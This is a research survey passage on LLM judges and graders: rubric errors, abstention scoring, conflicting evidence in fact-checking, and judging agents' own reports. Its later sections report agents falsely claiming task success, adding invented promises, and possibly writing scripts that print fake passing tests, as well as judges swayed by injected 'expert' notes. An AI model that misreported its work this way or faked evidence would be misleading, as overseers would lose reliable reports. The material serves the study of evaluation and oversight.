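Tests written by the model that wrote the rubric can miss the rubric's mistakes. In one experiment, a model wrote 72 test reports with the verdicts it expected, and the judge agreed on at least 71 of them. Yet only 5.6% of the reports that were actually correct passed under the rubric, because the tests and the rubric shared the same mistaken requirements. A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised that figure to more than 80%.

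The most reliable safeguard combined two rules. One stopped models from changing questions that came from people or labelled examples, and the other used labelled reports to block harmful additions and the loss of catches that only one question made. In 9 of the 10 revision sequences where models could do more than delete or merge, the rubric stayed within 5 points of its starting quality. In the exception, the software failed to recognise a rewritten question and treated it as new. All the judges and revisers were Claude models, and the samples were small, so differences of a few points may be noise, but the fall from 97.2% to 5.6% is too large to be.

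### Rules supplied from memory

A grader may also have no rubric in its prompt and rely on rules it learned in training. In 2024, OpenAI described a related approach, deliberative alignment, which trains a model on the text of safety policies so that it can recall the relevant rules while reasoning about a request. That method was for models that answer users, but a grader trained in a similar way would depend on recalling its rules correctly. A grader that has only a summary of its rubric, or that read the rubric much earlier in a long context, might too.

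Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, studied a related problem in guardrails, which are models that screen conversations for violations of a written policy. They tested whether a guardrail keeps enforcing a rule after the developer removes it. For each conversation that violated the policy, they deleted only the rule or rules it broke, so the correct verdict became "safe".

The verdict changed to "safe" for 64% of these conversations with Qwen3-4B, 82% with the same model in reasoning mode, and 36% with DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies. DynaGuard and the reasoning version of Qwen had been about equally good at finding violations when the full policy was in the prompt, so the gap between them probably doesn't come from a difference in general ability.

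The researchers attribute the failures partly to general ideas about safety that the models acquired in training. Another possibility is that a remaining rule sometimes covered the same conversation. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers rearranged the list of rules, although the order shouldn't matter.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images. It pairs an image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and a guardrail model gets credit only if both verdicts are right. A model that always answers "safe" therefore gets no credit, even though half of its individual verdicts are right.

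None of these experiments directly measures misremembering. A guardrail that still flags a conversation after the developer deletes a rule may be accurately recalling a rule from training and applying it where it no longer belongs. Researchers could measure recall errors by comparing a grader's verdicts when it has the full rubric in front of it with its verdicts when it has to rely on training, a summary or a distant part of the context. They would also need to repeat each condition, as in the scale-reversal test, to separate forgetting from ordinary variation between runs.

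## How graders rule on missing or conflicting evidence

Even a grader that applies its rubric exactly as written may lack the evidence to reach a verdict. Suppose the grader in the refund example must decide whether the assistant issued the refund, and it now receives the tool log. If the log shows that the payment system rejected the request, the evidence refutes the assistant's claim. If the log stops before the payment step, the evidence neither supports nor refutes it. If the refund tool reported success but a later lookup found no payment, the evidence conflicts.

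A criterion can also be undecidable because the situation it describes never arose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes a criterion on whether a chatbot can recover from its own errors. In a sample of 125 ratings on that criterion, 29 were "not applicable", mostly with a note that the chatbot hadn't made any errors. LLM judges also abstained on this criterion far more often than on others. More evidence wouldn't help here, so it makes sense to leave the criterion out of the score. The right treatment is less obvious when a criterion does apply but the evidence doesn't show whether it was met.

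### What an undecided criterion is worth

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. A response meets six and fails one, and the judge can't decide the other three. The score depends on how the aggregation rule treats those three:

- If they count as met, the score is 9/10, or 0.90.
- If they count as failed, it is 6/10, or 0.60.
- If the rule excludes them, it is 6/7, or 0.86.

A competing response meets seven criteria and fails three, so it scores 0.70 under every default. It beats the first response if undecided criteria count as failures and loses otherwise, so the choice of default can determine which response wins.

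Excluding undecided criteria gives the same score as assuming that the response would meet them at the same rate as the others. If a response meets one criterion and the judge can't decide the other nine, it scores 1.00, the same as a response that meets all ten. In Rao and Callison-Burch's software, a response scores 0 if the judge can't assess any of the criteria, as though it had failed them all. They excluded undecided criteria in their own benchmark runs, but developers can choose to give partial credit instead. Half credit for each undecided criterion would give the response with one criterion met and nine undecided a score of 0.55.

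Counting an abstention as zero can be lenient. Some rubrics contain penalties, criteria with negative weights for faults such as a dangerous recommendation. Under Rao and Callison-Burch's scoring formula, a zero on a penalty means no deduction, so the response gets the benefit of the doubt.

Many judges can't abstain, and their prompts set the default ruling for cases of doubt. The prompt for grading students' answers in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tells the judge to choose "false" when in doubt about a yes-or-no criterion and the lower level when in doubt on a scale. The judge in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) may mark a criterion as satisfied only if the response clearly and completely satisfies it. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, allows only pass or fail and keeps every criterion in the denominator, so any criterion the judge doesn't pass lowers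 the score.

These defaults are easiest to defend when the missing item belongs in the response. The judge in *RubricArmor* (2026) must fail a criterion if the answer lacks required content, which is reasonable because the omission is the fault. The same default is harsher on an answer that gives the right figure from a source the judge can't open.

How a grader counts undecided claims can affect a score far more than the errors it finds. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and a judge check individual claims against Wikipedia. For subjects Wikipedia covered, the judge marked 68.4% of the claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as undecided. The articles are therefore about 68% accurate if undecided claims count as false, about 99% if they count as true, and about 98% if they are excluded. A judge with only two labels, "supported"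 and "not supported", would have combined the refuted and undecided claims, making it impossible to distinguish errors from gaps in Wikipedia.

A third label doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it correctly. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and classed only 24 claims as refuted, so the annotator disagreed with at least nine of the judge's 33 refutations.

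### When abstaining pays

Whether a grader should abstain depends on how its own verdicts are scored. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and an abstention earns a. If the grader's best verdict has probability p of being right, its expected score for deciding is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

Deciding is better than abstaining when this exceeds a, which gives the threshold:

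p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

If a correct verdict scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong verdict scores −4, the grader should give a verdict only when the probability that it is correct is above 0.8. If a wrong verdict scores −1 instead, the threshold falls to 0.5. When there are only two possible verdicts, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a 1-point penalty gives the grader no reason to abstain.

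Plain accuracy gives 1 for a right verdict and 0 for anything else, so a and c are both zero, and so is the threshold. A grader scored this way should always guess, however weak the evidence. If every case in a test set is labelled either "supported" or "refuted" and an abstention counts as an error, developers who choose the judge with the highest accuracy will tend to favour judges that guess. If the correct label for some cases is "not enough information", that verdict can also be right, but the best strategy is still to always give the most likely label.

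The scoring can change which of two judges ranks higher. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each claim came with the evidence the dataset's annotators had collected, mixed with passages written for other claims. The judges could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information".

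A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got 186 verdicts right, while one with 27 billion got 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" much more often. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the attack and the jail sentence but didn't name the men, and only the smaller model accepted it as support.

Excluding answers of "not enough information", the smaller model gave 153 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones, and the larger gave 118 right and 28 wrong. If a right verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and an abstention earns nothing, the smaller model scores 153 − 50c and the larger scores 118 − 28c. The larger model scores higher when c exceeds 35/22, or about 1.6, so a developer who considers a wrong verdict twice as bad as a right one is good should prefer the larger model despite its lower accuracy. The researchers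 caution that they developed the prompt with the smaller model, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage.

### Why conflicting evidence is different

The threshold works when a claim is either true or false and the grader is unsure which, but conflicting evidence may not fit this description. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a country had 75,000 flu deaths in 2019 and almost none in 2020. The evidence puts the 2019 figure at 21,909 but confirms the 2020 figure. "Supported" and "refuted" are both poor verdicts on the whole claim, even if the grader is very confident about which is closer.

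The threshold would still work if p were the probability that "refuted" is the correct label out of all four, but the confidence judges report doesn't seem to measure this. When Xu's panel of three judges gave a verdict of supported or refuted on evidence labelled conflicting, its average confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 when such a verdict was correct. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.90 reduced these verdicts on conflicting evidence from 28 to 16 out of 150, but it also reduced accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 65%.

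Missing and conflicting evidence also need different remedies. Looking for more evidence may settle the question when a grader has too little, but when it already has strong evidence on both sides, it may only find more evidence that conflicts. If the grader returns "abstain" in both cases, whoever has to act on the verdict can't tell from it which problem the grader had.

### Choosing a side

Xu tested how often judges use labels that don't take a side. Of the 285 AVeriTeC claims in the test, 150 were labeled "conflicting", 35 "not enough evidence", 50 "supported" and 50 "refuted". The judges received the evidence that annotators had collected, so a failed search can't explain the cases where they ignored one side of a conflict.

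The prompt strongly encouraged the judges to report conflicts. It listed four situations that call for the "conflicting" label, told the judges not to label such cases "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all labeled "conflicting". Xu tested a panel that decided by majority vote (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini) and four newer judges individually. Xu also gave the newer judges a plain prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels.

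| Judge | Took a side on conflicting evidence | Took a side on insufficient evidence | Took a side on conflicting evidence, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17.1% | Not tested |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% |

Xu calls the failure on conflicting evidence "cherry-pick override", but concludes that conflict isn't the specific cause, because judges also took sides when the evidence was insufficient. The panel and Mistral each took sides at very similar rates on the two kinds of evidence. The rates were further apart for GPT-5.6 Terra, though the estimates are rough with only 35 cases of insufficient evidence. On a second dataset, three of the four newer judges took sides more often on insufficient evidence than on conflicting evidence,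 and the fourth did so equally often. But the conflicts in that dataset were made by combining Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, so in some cases the later sentence may be an update.

With the plain prompt, which is closer to what many developers write, all four judges took a side on about 60% of the conflicts. Detailed instructions clearly help, but Xu gives contradictory accounts of whether they also made judges more likely to label one-sided evidence as conflicting.

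Majority voting hid some of the conflicts. Of 27 panel verdicts that took a side on conflicting evidence, 14 were unanimous. In the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side. If the panel had reported a conflict whenever any judge did, it would have taken a side on conflicting evidence 10.0% of the time instead of 18.7%, but its accuracy on one-sided evidence would have fallen from 78% to 67%.

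### Whether the judges noticed the conflict

A judge might take a side because it missed the opposing evidence. To check this, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict or the four labels. The judge had to indicate whether the evidence contained both significant support and significant refutation, and quote a passage for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively, so they weren't just answering yes to everything. Xu excluded the other two judges under a rule set in advance, which discarded the results for any judge that failed to recognise at least 70% of the conflicts it had itself reported.

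These results show that the two judges could find the opposing evidence when asked about it, but the new question pointed them to the conflict, so they may not have taken that evidence into account in their original verdicts.

In another experiment, the judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with that list available. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 18% of the conflicting cases, down from 29%. But in two-thirds of the cases where it still took a side, its own list contained evidence for the other side. It also labelled one-sided evidence as conflicting 20% of the time, up from 9%, so part of the improvement came from using the label more freely. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b improved by 8 to 9 points without a clear increase in false conflicts, and Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

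The main limitation is that nobody independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels. Xu planned a review by two people but completed only a trial round of 20 claims. One reviewer identified three real conflicts, and the other identified two different ones. In a separate reading of the same 20 claims, nine were too vague to be true or false, often because they gave no date or used a word such as "unfair" without a standard. The rates in the table therefore measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, and some verdicts counted as errors may be reasonable.

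The dataset's labels matter less in cases where the judge recognised the conflict. Under the prompt, the judge had to report a conflict when evidence supported and refuted the same part of a claim. If it later quotes significant evidence on both sides, its earlier verdict is hard to reconcile with its own reading of the evidence, whether or not the label is right.

### Deciding without the evidence

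Pavlíček and colleagues tested how graders handle evidence that doesn't settle a claim. For the same 300 AVeriTeC claims, they replaced the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims on related topics, so the expected verdict was "not enough information".

Without the evidence, the smaller Qwen model still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and 27 of those verdicts (63%) matched the dataset's label. The larger model decided 21, of which 17 (81%) matched. Giving the same verdict on every claim would have matched at most 35% of the full set. Most of the models' verdicts were the same as the ones they gave when they had the evidence.

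One explanation is that the models' training data covered the claims, since AVeriTeC takes them from published fact-checks. The replacement passages were on similar topics, so they may also have contained relevant information by chance. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat every decided verdict as an error. Repeating the test with no passages would better estimate how much the models relied on training data.

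If the models did rely on memory, that is a problem for some grading tasks but not others. A grader can reasonably use what it learned in training to judge whether a claim is true, but not to judge whether a report's sources support the claim, because a true claim with an irrelevant citation should fail. Measuring accuracy against the true answer would give the grader credit for using memory in both cases. Memory also works better for public facts than for private events. No model could have learned in training whether a particular customer received a refund, so without the log it could only estimate how often such messages are true.

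Requiring a quotation doesn't always prevent unsupported verdicts. The researchers also tested a system in which two model roles quoted passages for or against a claim, a program checked that the quotations were genuine, and another model judged what each quotation showed. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the version built on the smaller model still decided 38 claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The system refuted it by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365, whose only connection to the claim was the number.

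A related experiment suggests that insufficient evidence is harder to recognise when it is on the right subject. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested the same small Qwen model on 65 claims about Wikipedia content labelled "not enough information". When the system searched a small collection that often had nothing on the subject, it got 49 right. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it got 14 right, and 48 of its 51 errors were verdicts of supported or refuted. A few of those verdicts may be defensible, since the full encyclopedia could contain evidence that the annotators missed, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the model often mistook related text for conclusive evidence.

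*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of graders that score a robot's progress, often from video, notes that few sets of training labels record whether the decisive evidence is visible. A grader trained without such labels has no direct way to learn to tell a robot that failed from one whose hand is out of view.

### The cost of requiring citations

A stricter approach is to reject any verdict that the grader can't back up with specific evidence. In the second study, Pavlíček and colleagues had the judge mark whether each passage supported or refuted the claim, and a program then applied four rules:

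- A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of supported also requires the judge to report that the evidence covers everything in the claim.
- The judge must answer "conflicting" if it marked passages on both sides, and may not do so otherwise.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

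If a verdict broke a rule, the program replaced it with "not enough information". On 293 claims with easily found evidence, this happened 24 times.

| Rule | Verdicts replaced | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Full coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reported speech | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

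The rules removed twice as many correct verdicts as they produced. The check on reported speech caused most of these losses, partly because it applied to claims that didn't report anyone's words. For example, it applied to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it treated the noun "states" as a verb.

The researchers repeated the test with ten judges from eight model families, this time without the check on reported speech. The rules replaced 114 verdicts, turning 57 right ones wrong and 22 wrong ones right. The net effect ranged from four more correct verdicts for one judge to 15 fewer for another. The latter judge often gave the right verdict but reported too little coverage. A rule's effect on accuracy therefore depends on how reliably the judge fills in the fields that the rule checks.

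These counts treat an unnecessary abstention as no better than a wrong verdict. In the ten-judge test, the other 35 verdicts that the rules replaced were wrong, and the abstentions that replaced them also counted as wrong. The rules therefore removed 57 right verdicts and 57 wrong ones in that test. If a right verdict earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong verdict loses c points, the rules leave the total score unchanged when c is 1 and raise it when c is higher. In the first test, they removed 10 right verdicts and 14 wrong ones, so they would raise the score if c were above about 0.71.

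The rules' effect also depends on how many claims have "not enough information" as the correct label, because that is the only verdict the rules substitute. It was correct for about a third of the Wikipedia claims, and the rules raised the number of correct verdicts on that dataset from 149 to 150. It was correct for only seven of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, and the rules lowered the number of correct verdicts on those 100 from 71 to 65.

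A system can abstain after such a check even when no evidence is missing. In the first test, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the dataset labelled supported or refuted, although the judge had received the annotators' complete evidence for 33 of them. The rules caused 18 of those 33 abstentions. The judge itself chose the other 15, often because it required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. For example, it didn't accept that a film described as science fiction wasn't a horror film. Searching for more evidence would be a poor response to most of these cases.

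Five of the 18 could be fixed without a new search. In these, the judge's reasoning and passage marks correctly pointed to "refuted", but the judge wrote "supported" as its verdict. The rule replaced these contradictory verdicts with abstentions. Taking the verdict from the passage marks would have given the right answer all five times. The same kind of contradiction occurred 27 times across eight of the ten judges, and the passage marks gave the correct label in 19 of those cases.

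## How graders judge an agent's account of its own work

An agent writes much of the evidence about its own work, whereas the evidence in the fact-checking tests came from people with no stake in the verdict. The record of a task usually ends with a message reporting what the agent did, and a grader may have little other evidence, as with the refund message.

The evidence that would confirm or refute an agent's message is often outside the text. You et al. list workspace files, database records, the state of a screen and the results of running code among the things a judge can't read from a supplied transcript. A tool log provides only some of this evidence. If an agent saves a spreadsheet and never reopens it, the log shows that it wrote the file, but may not show whether the formulas work.

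*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated customer service task that put the same $15.50 checkout through twice. Its reply passed the check on wording, and its tool calls passed the checks on which tools it used and in what order. But the duplicate left the customer's loyalty balance at 310 instead of 155, and only a check of the database caught the error.

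The benchmark has 555 tasks, each with its own list of checks, and a run succeeds only if it passes all of them. For four systems, counting only the check on the reply would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points, or about 60 tasks. Most of the difference came from 45 to 50 tasks in which the agent hadn't made the required tool calls. A task with no check on the reply passes automatically in this count, so the figure measures how much reply-only grading leaves out rather than how often a persuasive reply fooled a judge.

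### False success

A false success is a task that an agent reports as completed when it wasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how common false successes are in two benchmarks.

The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and a program compares the final database with the one the task required. Of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching their closing messages for phrases such as "successfully", which marked a false success, and "I'm unable to", which marked an honest failure. There were 616 false successes (36% of failures), 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

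False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the lowest and highest shares among the models. Reasoning didn't prevent them in the Qwen model, which tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was nearly half in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. Agents may have made fewer false claims in the telecoms tasks because the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one such domain and 15 cases.

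In AppWorld, the second benchmark, coding agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so no one has to interpret a message to label the agent's claim. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%) of 1,879 failed runs. Those totals exclude runs that stopped without writing anything and two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. The models were old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

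Advani then tested whether five LLM judges could tell the false successes in tau2-bench from the real ones, using about 100 of each. The test used AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| What the judge received | Average of five judges | Best judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
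|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| The record without the closing message | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| The full record and a five-point checklist | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Only the user's requests and the tool outputs | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Removing the closing message improved the scores of four of the five judges, as one would expect if the message was misleading them. But with groups of this size, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most differences between the rows could be noise. It is clearer that every score is low. Three of the judges were also tested with the benchmark's own task specification, which didn't raise the best score above 0.64.

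Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed and failed to use it. This is plausible for many runs, since the full record includes the tool outputs. But the study didn't establish whether each run's record showed the failure, so some misses may have been unavoidable. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025.

The wording of the messages clearly affected the scores. Three judges gave failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs with confident wording than to runs in which the agent admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that says it couldn't do something has usually failed. A claim of success is much weaker evidence, since an agent can make it whether or not the task is done.

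The AppWorld test of judges is harder to interpret. The judges saw only the sequence of requests that the agent had sent to the apps, and had to say whether it completed the task. The best AUROC for separating false successes from honest failures was 0.54. But the agent had failed in every case, so a judge that correctly answered "no" each time with equal confidence would score 0.5. The low score therefore doesn't show that judges fail to detect failure.

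Advani got better results on tau2-bench with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in the records. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a developer could review only 10% of runs, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's selection, which is hardly more than a random one would include. But the classifier only learns how failed runs tend to read, and it doesn't verify anything either. Its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse. Half the runs it selected at the 10% level were real successes, so it is better suited to choosing runs for review than to giving verdicts.

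### Visible and invisible faults

To tell whether a judge overlooked the evidence or never had it, a researcher has to know exactly what is wrong with each run and where the fault shows. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) meets this requirement with a simulated support desk, where a scripted agent handles each request correctly. A program then makes one change to the script and runs it again, so every faulty run has a clean version that differs only in the fault and its consequences.

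The judges assessed 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. There were six types of fault, and four of them left the agent's final reply exactly as it was:

- The agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.
- It refunded the wrong amount.
- It looked up the policy for a product code that didn't exist.
- It looked up the order again when it should have looked up the policy.

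In the other two types, the agent stopped before finishing the task, or it added an invented promise to its reply.

One judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for the faulty and clean versions of each run and had no way to tell them apart. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each type, but it flagged the clean versions just as often. For example, it objected to 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so it would also flag most faults of these types that the program inserted into such refunds.

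Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other to get the paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean versions flagged

Δ is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of clean versions it flags. A judge that flags 76% of each has a Δ of 0, and one that flags every faulty run and no clean one has a Δ of 1. A smaller judge in the study flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a detection rate of 99% but a Δ of about zero.

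The meaning of a Δ of zero depends on whether the fault was visible in the judge's input, which the detection rate alone can't show. If it wasn't visible, Δ must average zero for any judge, and the remedy is to supply more evidence. If it was visible and Δ is still near zero, the judge missed it, and more evidence won't necessarily help.

When the 14-billion-parameter model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. Both the evidence and the instructions differed in this version of the judge, so Mohammadi also varied them separately. The table gives Δ for the same four types of fault.

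| Instruction | Reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the reply | 0 | 0.69 |
| Check each step | About 0 | 1.00 |

No instruction could make the judge find a fault that its input didn't contain, but having the evidence wasn't always enough. When the judge saw every step but had instructions to assess only the reply, it still flagged all 100 faulty refunds, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong lookups.

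Every judge could have caught the invented promises, because they were visible in the reply. One reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record showed no subscription. The judge that checked each step confirmed that the agent had followed the procedure and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Giving this judge the steps made it check them, but it still usually accepted what the agent added in the reply. It caught an invented apology voucher all eight times, but flagged the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In 11 of the 41 misses, its explanation mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

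The numbers come from one simulated environment, and the invented promises were drawn from only four sentences. Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model act as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13. The judge that checked each step flagged only six of those 13 runs. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, did nothing more, and replied as though it had resolved the case. These runs resemble the false successes in Advani's study, and the judge missed them despite having the full record.

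### Counting only tool outputs as evidence

One remedy is to stop treating the agent's statements as evidence. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, built a grading method around this rule:

1. A language model writes a checklist for each task from the instructions and the official tests, without seeing any agent's attempt. Each item must quote the instruction it comes from.
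2. A program rejects items whose quotation or test doesn't exist.
3. A judge reads the execution log and marks each item YES, NO or ABSTAIN. Only tool outputs and file contents shown in the log count as evidence.
4. The score is the number of YES items divided by the number of YES and NO items.

If the only evidence of a refund in the log were the agent's own message, the judge would mark the item "the refund was issued" as ABSTAIN, and the item would be left out of the score. Because excluding undecided items has the drawbacks described earlier, Qin and colleagues separately report the share of items the judge could decide.

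The method was tested on 4,455 runs from SkillsBench, a set of tool-using tasks with official pass-or-fail tests. The checklist scores separated passing from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.689. When the same judge gave each run one overall mark from 0 to 10, the AUROC was 0.619. On runs scored both ways, the estimated gain from the checklist was 0.056, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.118, so its advantage is likely but not certain.

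A checklist of five generic questions scored only 0.613, which suggests that the items need to be specific to the task. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the rule against counting the agent's claims. Advani's judges improved little when given only requests and tool outputs, so removing the agent's words is probably not enough unless the judge is also told what to look for.

Another experiment tested more directly whether the judge used the evidence. The researchers took 218 items the judge had marked YES, replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value, and ran the judge again. It changed its answer to NO for 73.5% of the items and to ABSTAIN for another 4.6%. It still answered YES for the remaining 22%.

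The method can't go beyond what the log shows. In one run, the log supported all nine checklist items, but the official tests rejected the file the agent had saved. The problem was worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, where the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. In comparisons of a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at the same bug, 58 of the 74 scorable pairs were ties. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, the successful attempt scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs and lower in only two.

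People also have difficulty telling successful runs from failed ones by the logs alone. When five annotators rated progress this way, they gave an average of 8.86 out of 10 to runs that had passed the official tests and 7.88 to runs that had failed.

Tool outputs aren't fully independent of the agent either. An agent that writes its own test script can make it print "all tests passed", and the log will record that line as a tool output. Qin and colleagues warn that a model trained on their score could learn to fabricate such evidence. A confirmation from a payment system the agent can't edit is much stronger evidence than text from a script the agent wrote.

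Judges can do well when the record shows the state of the environment. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 attempts by agents to complete tasks on a phone. A simple judge that saw the agent's actions and a sample of screenshots matched human labels up to 90.9% of the time. In a version with only three screenshots, adding the agent's own reasoning raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for one model and not at all for another, so the agent's account added little once the judge could see the screen. But the annotators worked from the same recordings, so if an order failed after the last screenshot, both they and the judge could have recorded a success.

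### Judges with tools

The other remedy is to let the judge gather evidence itself. In You and colleagues' description, the judge repeatedly chooses a check, such as querying a database or running a test, and adds the result to the evidence it has, until it gives a verdict. In the refund example, it could look up the payment record and find a fault that was otherwise invisible. The survey's comparison of five judges that carry out checks found uneven gains, although the benchmarks mostly measured agreement with preferences rather than success at finding missing evidence.

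A grader can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools and the agent's full record, then added a note to the prompt saying that an expert had already reviewed the work. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 queried the database, found all 200 records and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With a note saying that the agent had failed, it ran similar queries and again found all 200 records, but wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed the run.

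The researchers repeated this with four judges and about 980 runs from five datasets. Each judge assessed a run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the run three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. The researchers mainly measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Range across datasets |
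|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 36% to 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5% | 28% | 6% to 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 12% to 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 3% to 27% |

The most accurate judge was also the easiest to sway overall. The 77% figure is the least certain because it comes from only 47 verdicts on database tasks. Sonnet's low rate may understate how easily it is swayed, since it produced the agent runs in two of the datasets and may have been less likely to change its verdicts on its own work.

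Even a remark by someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the run overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets. The expert's note overturned 31% in the same comparison.

Some deference to an expert is reasonable. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right with probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the judge with probability 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, so the expert is three times as likely to be right. But this calculation uses the judge's average accuracy, and in the database case the judge had been 99% confident after counting the records. The expert would have to be right more than 99% of the time to justify the change. The note also contained no reason that the judge could weigh against its own findings.

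The researchers had a panel of three language models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. In 75% of Opus's cases and 67% of Sonnet's, the panel found that the judge had investigated much as before and reached the same conclusion, then reversed its verdict to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented a reason to agree. The panel's classifications are also LLM judgments, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the database case shows the pattern in the judge's own words.

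The notes came from a supposed expert, not from the agent, so the study doesn't directly measure how far a judge with tools trusts an agent's closing message. Two of its results come closer. Notes claiming that the work met every requirement overturned 5% to 36% of correct "fail" verdicts, depending on the dataset, though notes claiming failure did more damage on four of the five datasets. The claim also moved verdicts when it was inserted partway through the record as though the agent had written it, but only about half as much as when it appeared in the judge's instructions.

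Brown and colleagues tried four ways to protect Sonnet. The most effective was one line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. This cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. Requiring the judge to list the task's criteria and cite an observation for each, which resembles an evidence-only checklist, cut it only to 16%. A judge can cite accurate evidence for a requirement and still find a reason to mark it unmet. In one case, Sonnet confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files, then failed the run because some of the new locations were "debatable".

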